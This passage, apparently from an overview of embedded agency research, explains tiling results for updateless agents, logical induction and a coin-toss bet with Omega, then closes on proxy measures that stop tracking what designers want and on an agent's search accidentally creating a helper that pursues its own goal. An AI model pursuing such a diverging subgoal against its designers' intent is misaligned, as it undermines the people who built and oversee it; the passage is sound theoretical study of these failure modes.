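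Their main theorem shows that, under several assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent has no strict preference for modifying itself. The agent knows that its later choice will be the one with the highest expected payoff, but not which choice that will be. The result meets the requirement that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting it, and applies to an agent that maximises expected payoff, not just one that aims for a threshold.

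The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one response, and the agent must not expect the coordination failures that UDT 1.0 is prone to. The strongest assumption is that, before the agent knows what its later choice will be, it values that choice at least as highly as if it did know. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes the assumption by allowing an error of up to ε in this estimate, but the agent might then prefer a self-modification by up to ε. For that preference to disappear, the error would have to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for all possible modifications together.

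The theorem also assumes that the agent can reason consistently about its own probabilities. Logical induction helps with this, but it is hard to combine with updatelessness. An inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done little computation by then. If an agent follows the policy that looks best according to those beliefs, it may commit itself to nonsense and ignore everything it works out later.

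Demski and colleagues use a bet to explain what they would like to happen instead. A perfect predictor, Omega, tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. With a fair coin, a policy of paying is worth (100 − 10)/2 = $45 on average, so an updateless agent pays even after it sees heads. Now suppose that the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and that Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. What the agent should do depends on how Omega decides whether to pay:

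- **If Omega asks what the agent would do after seeing these same practice tosses**, the agent should use them to estimate the bias. It should pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11.
- **If Omega considers everything the agent might have done after any practice tosses**, the agent should always pay, as it would with a fair coin.

An updateless agent can therefore learn from evidence in the ordinary way unless it has a reason not to. Demski and colleagues want the same to hold for what an agent learns by thinking, so that later, better calculations can replace its early guesses. It isn't clear how to achieve this, because an agent that learns by thinking has no well-defined list of observations to respond to, and a complete description of its beliefs on any day is far longer than any sentence it has assigned a probability so far. They sketch a way around the second problem, based on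 unpublished work by Eisenstat, but only conjecture that it will lead to a satisfactory tiling theorem.

### Goals and inner conflict

The proof-based model leaves out some parts of embedded agency. Its agent tries to maximize the number returned by a known world program. That number is always the right measure of success, and the measure never changes, so two problems cannot arise. The first is that people who build an agent may be unable to say exactly what they want, and a measure that usually goes along with it may stop doing so once an agent tries hard to increase it. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height and ability are correlated, but the tallest players will predictably be worse than the general trend suggests. The second problem is that an agent may learn that the things it values don't appear in its best theory of the world,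 as someone who cares about tables and chairs might on learning that physics includes only particles.

The agent in the model also has no parts with conflicting goals. Its search procedure only checks proofs. The search can mislead the agent, as it does in the five-and-ten problem, but neither the procedure nor the proofs have goals. Outside the model, an agent with a large goal may create a helper to pursue part of it, such as making money to fund the rest, and the helper may keep making money at the expense of the original goal. Demski and Garrabrant warn that an agent can create such a helper by accident, because a search through a sufficiently rich set of possibilities may turn up something that is itself pursuing a goal.
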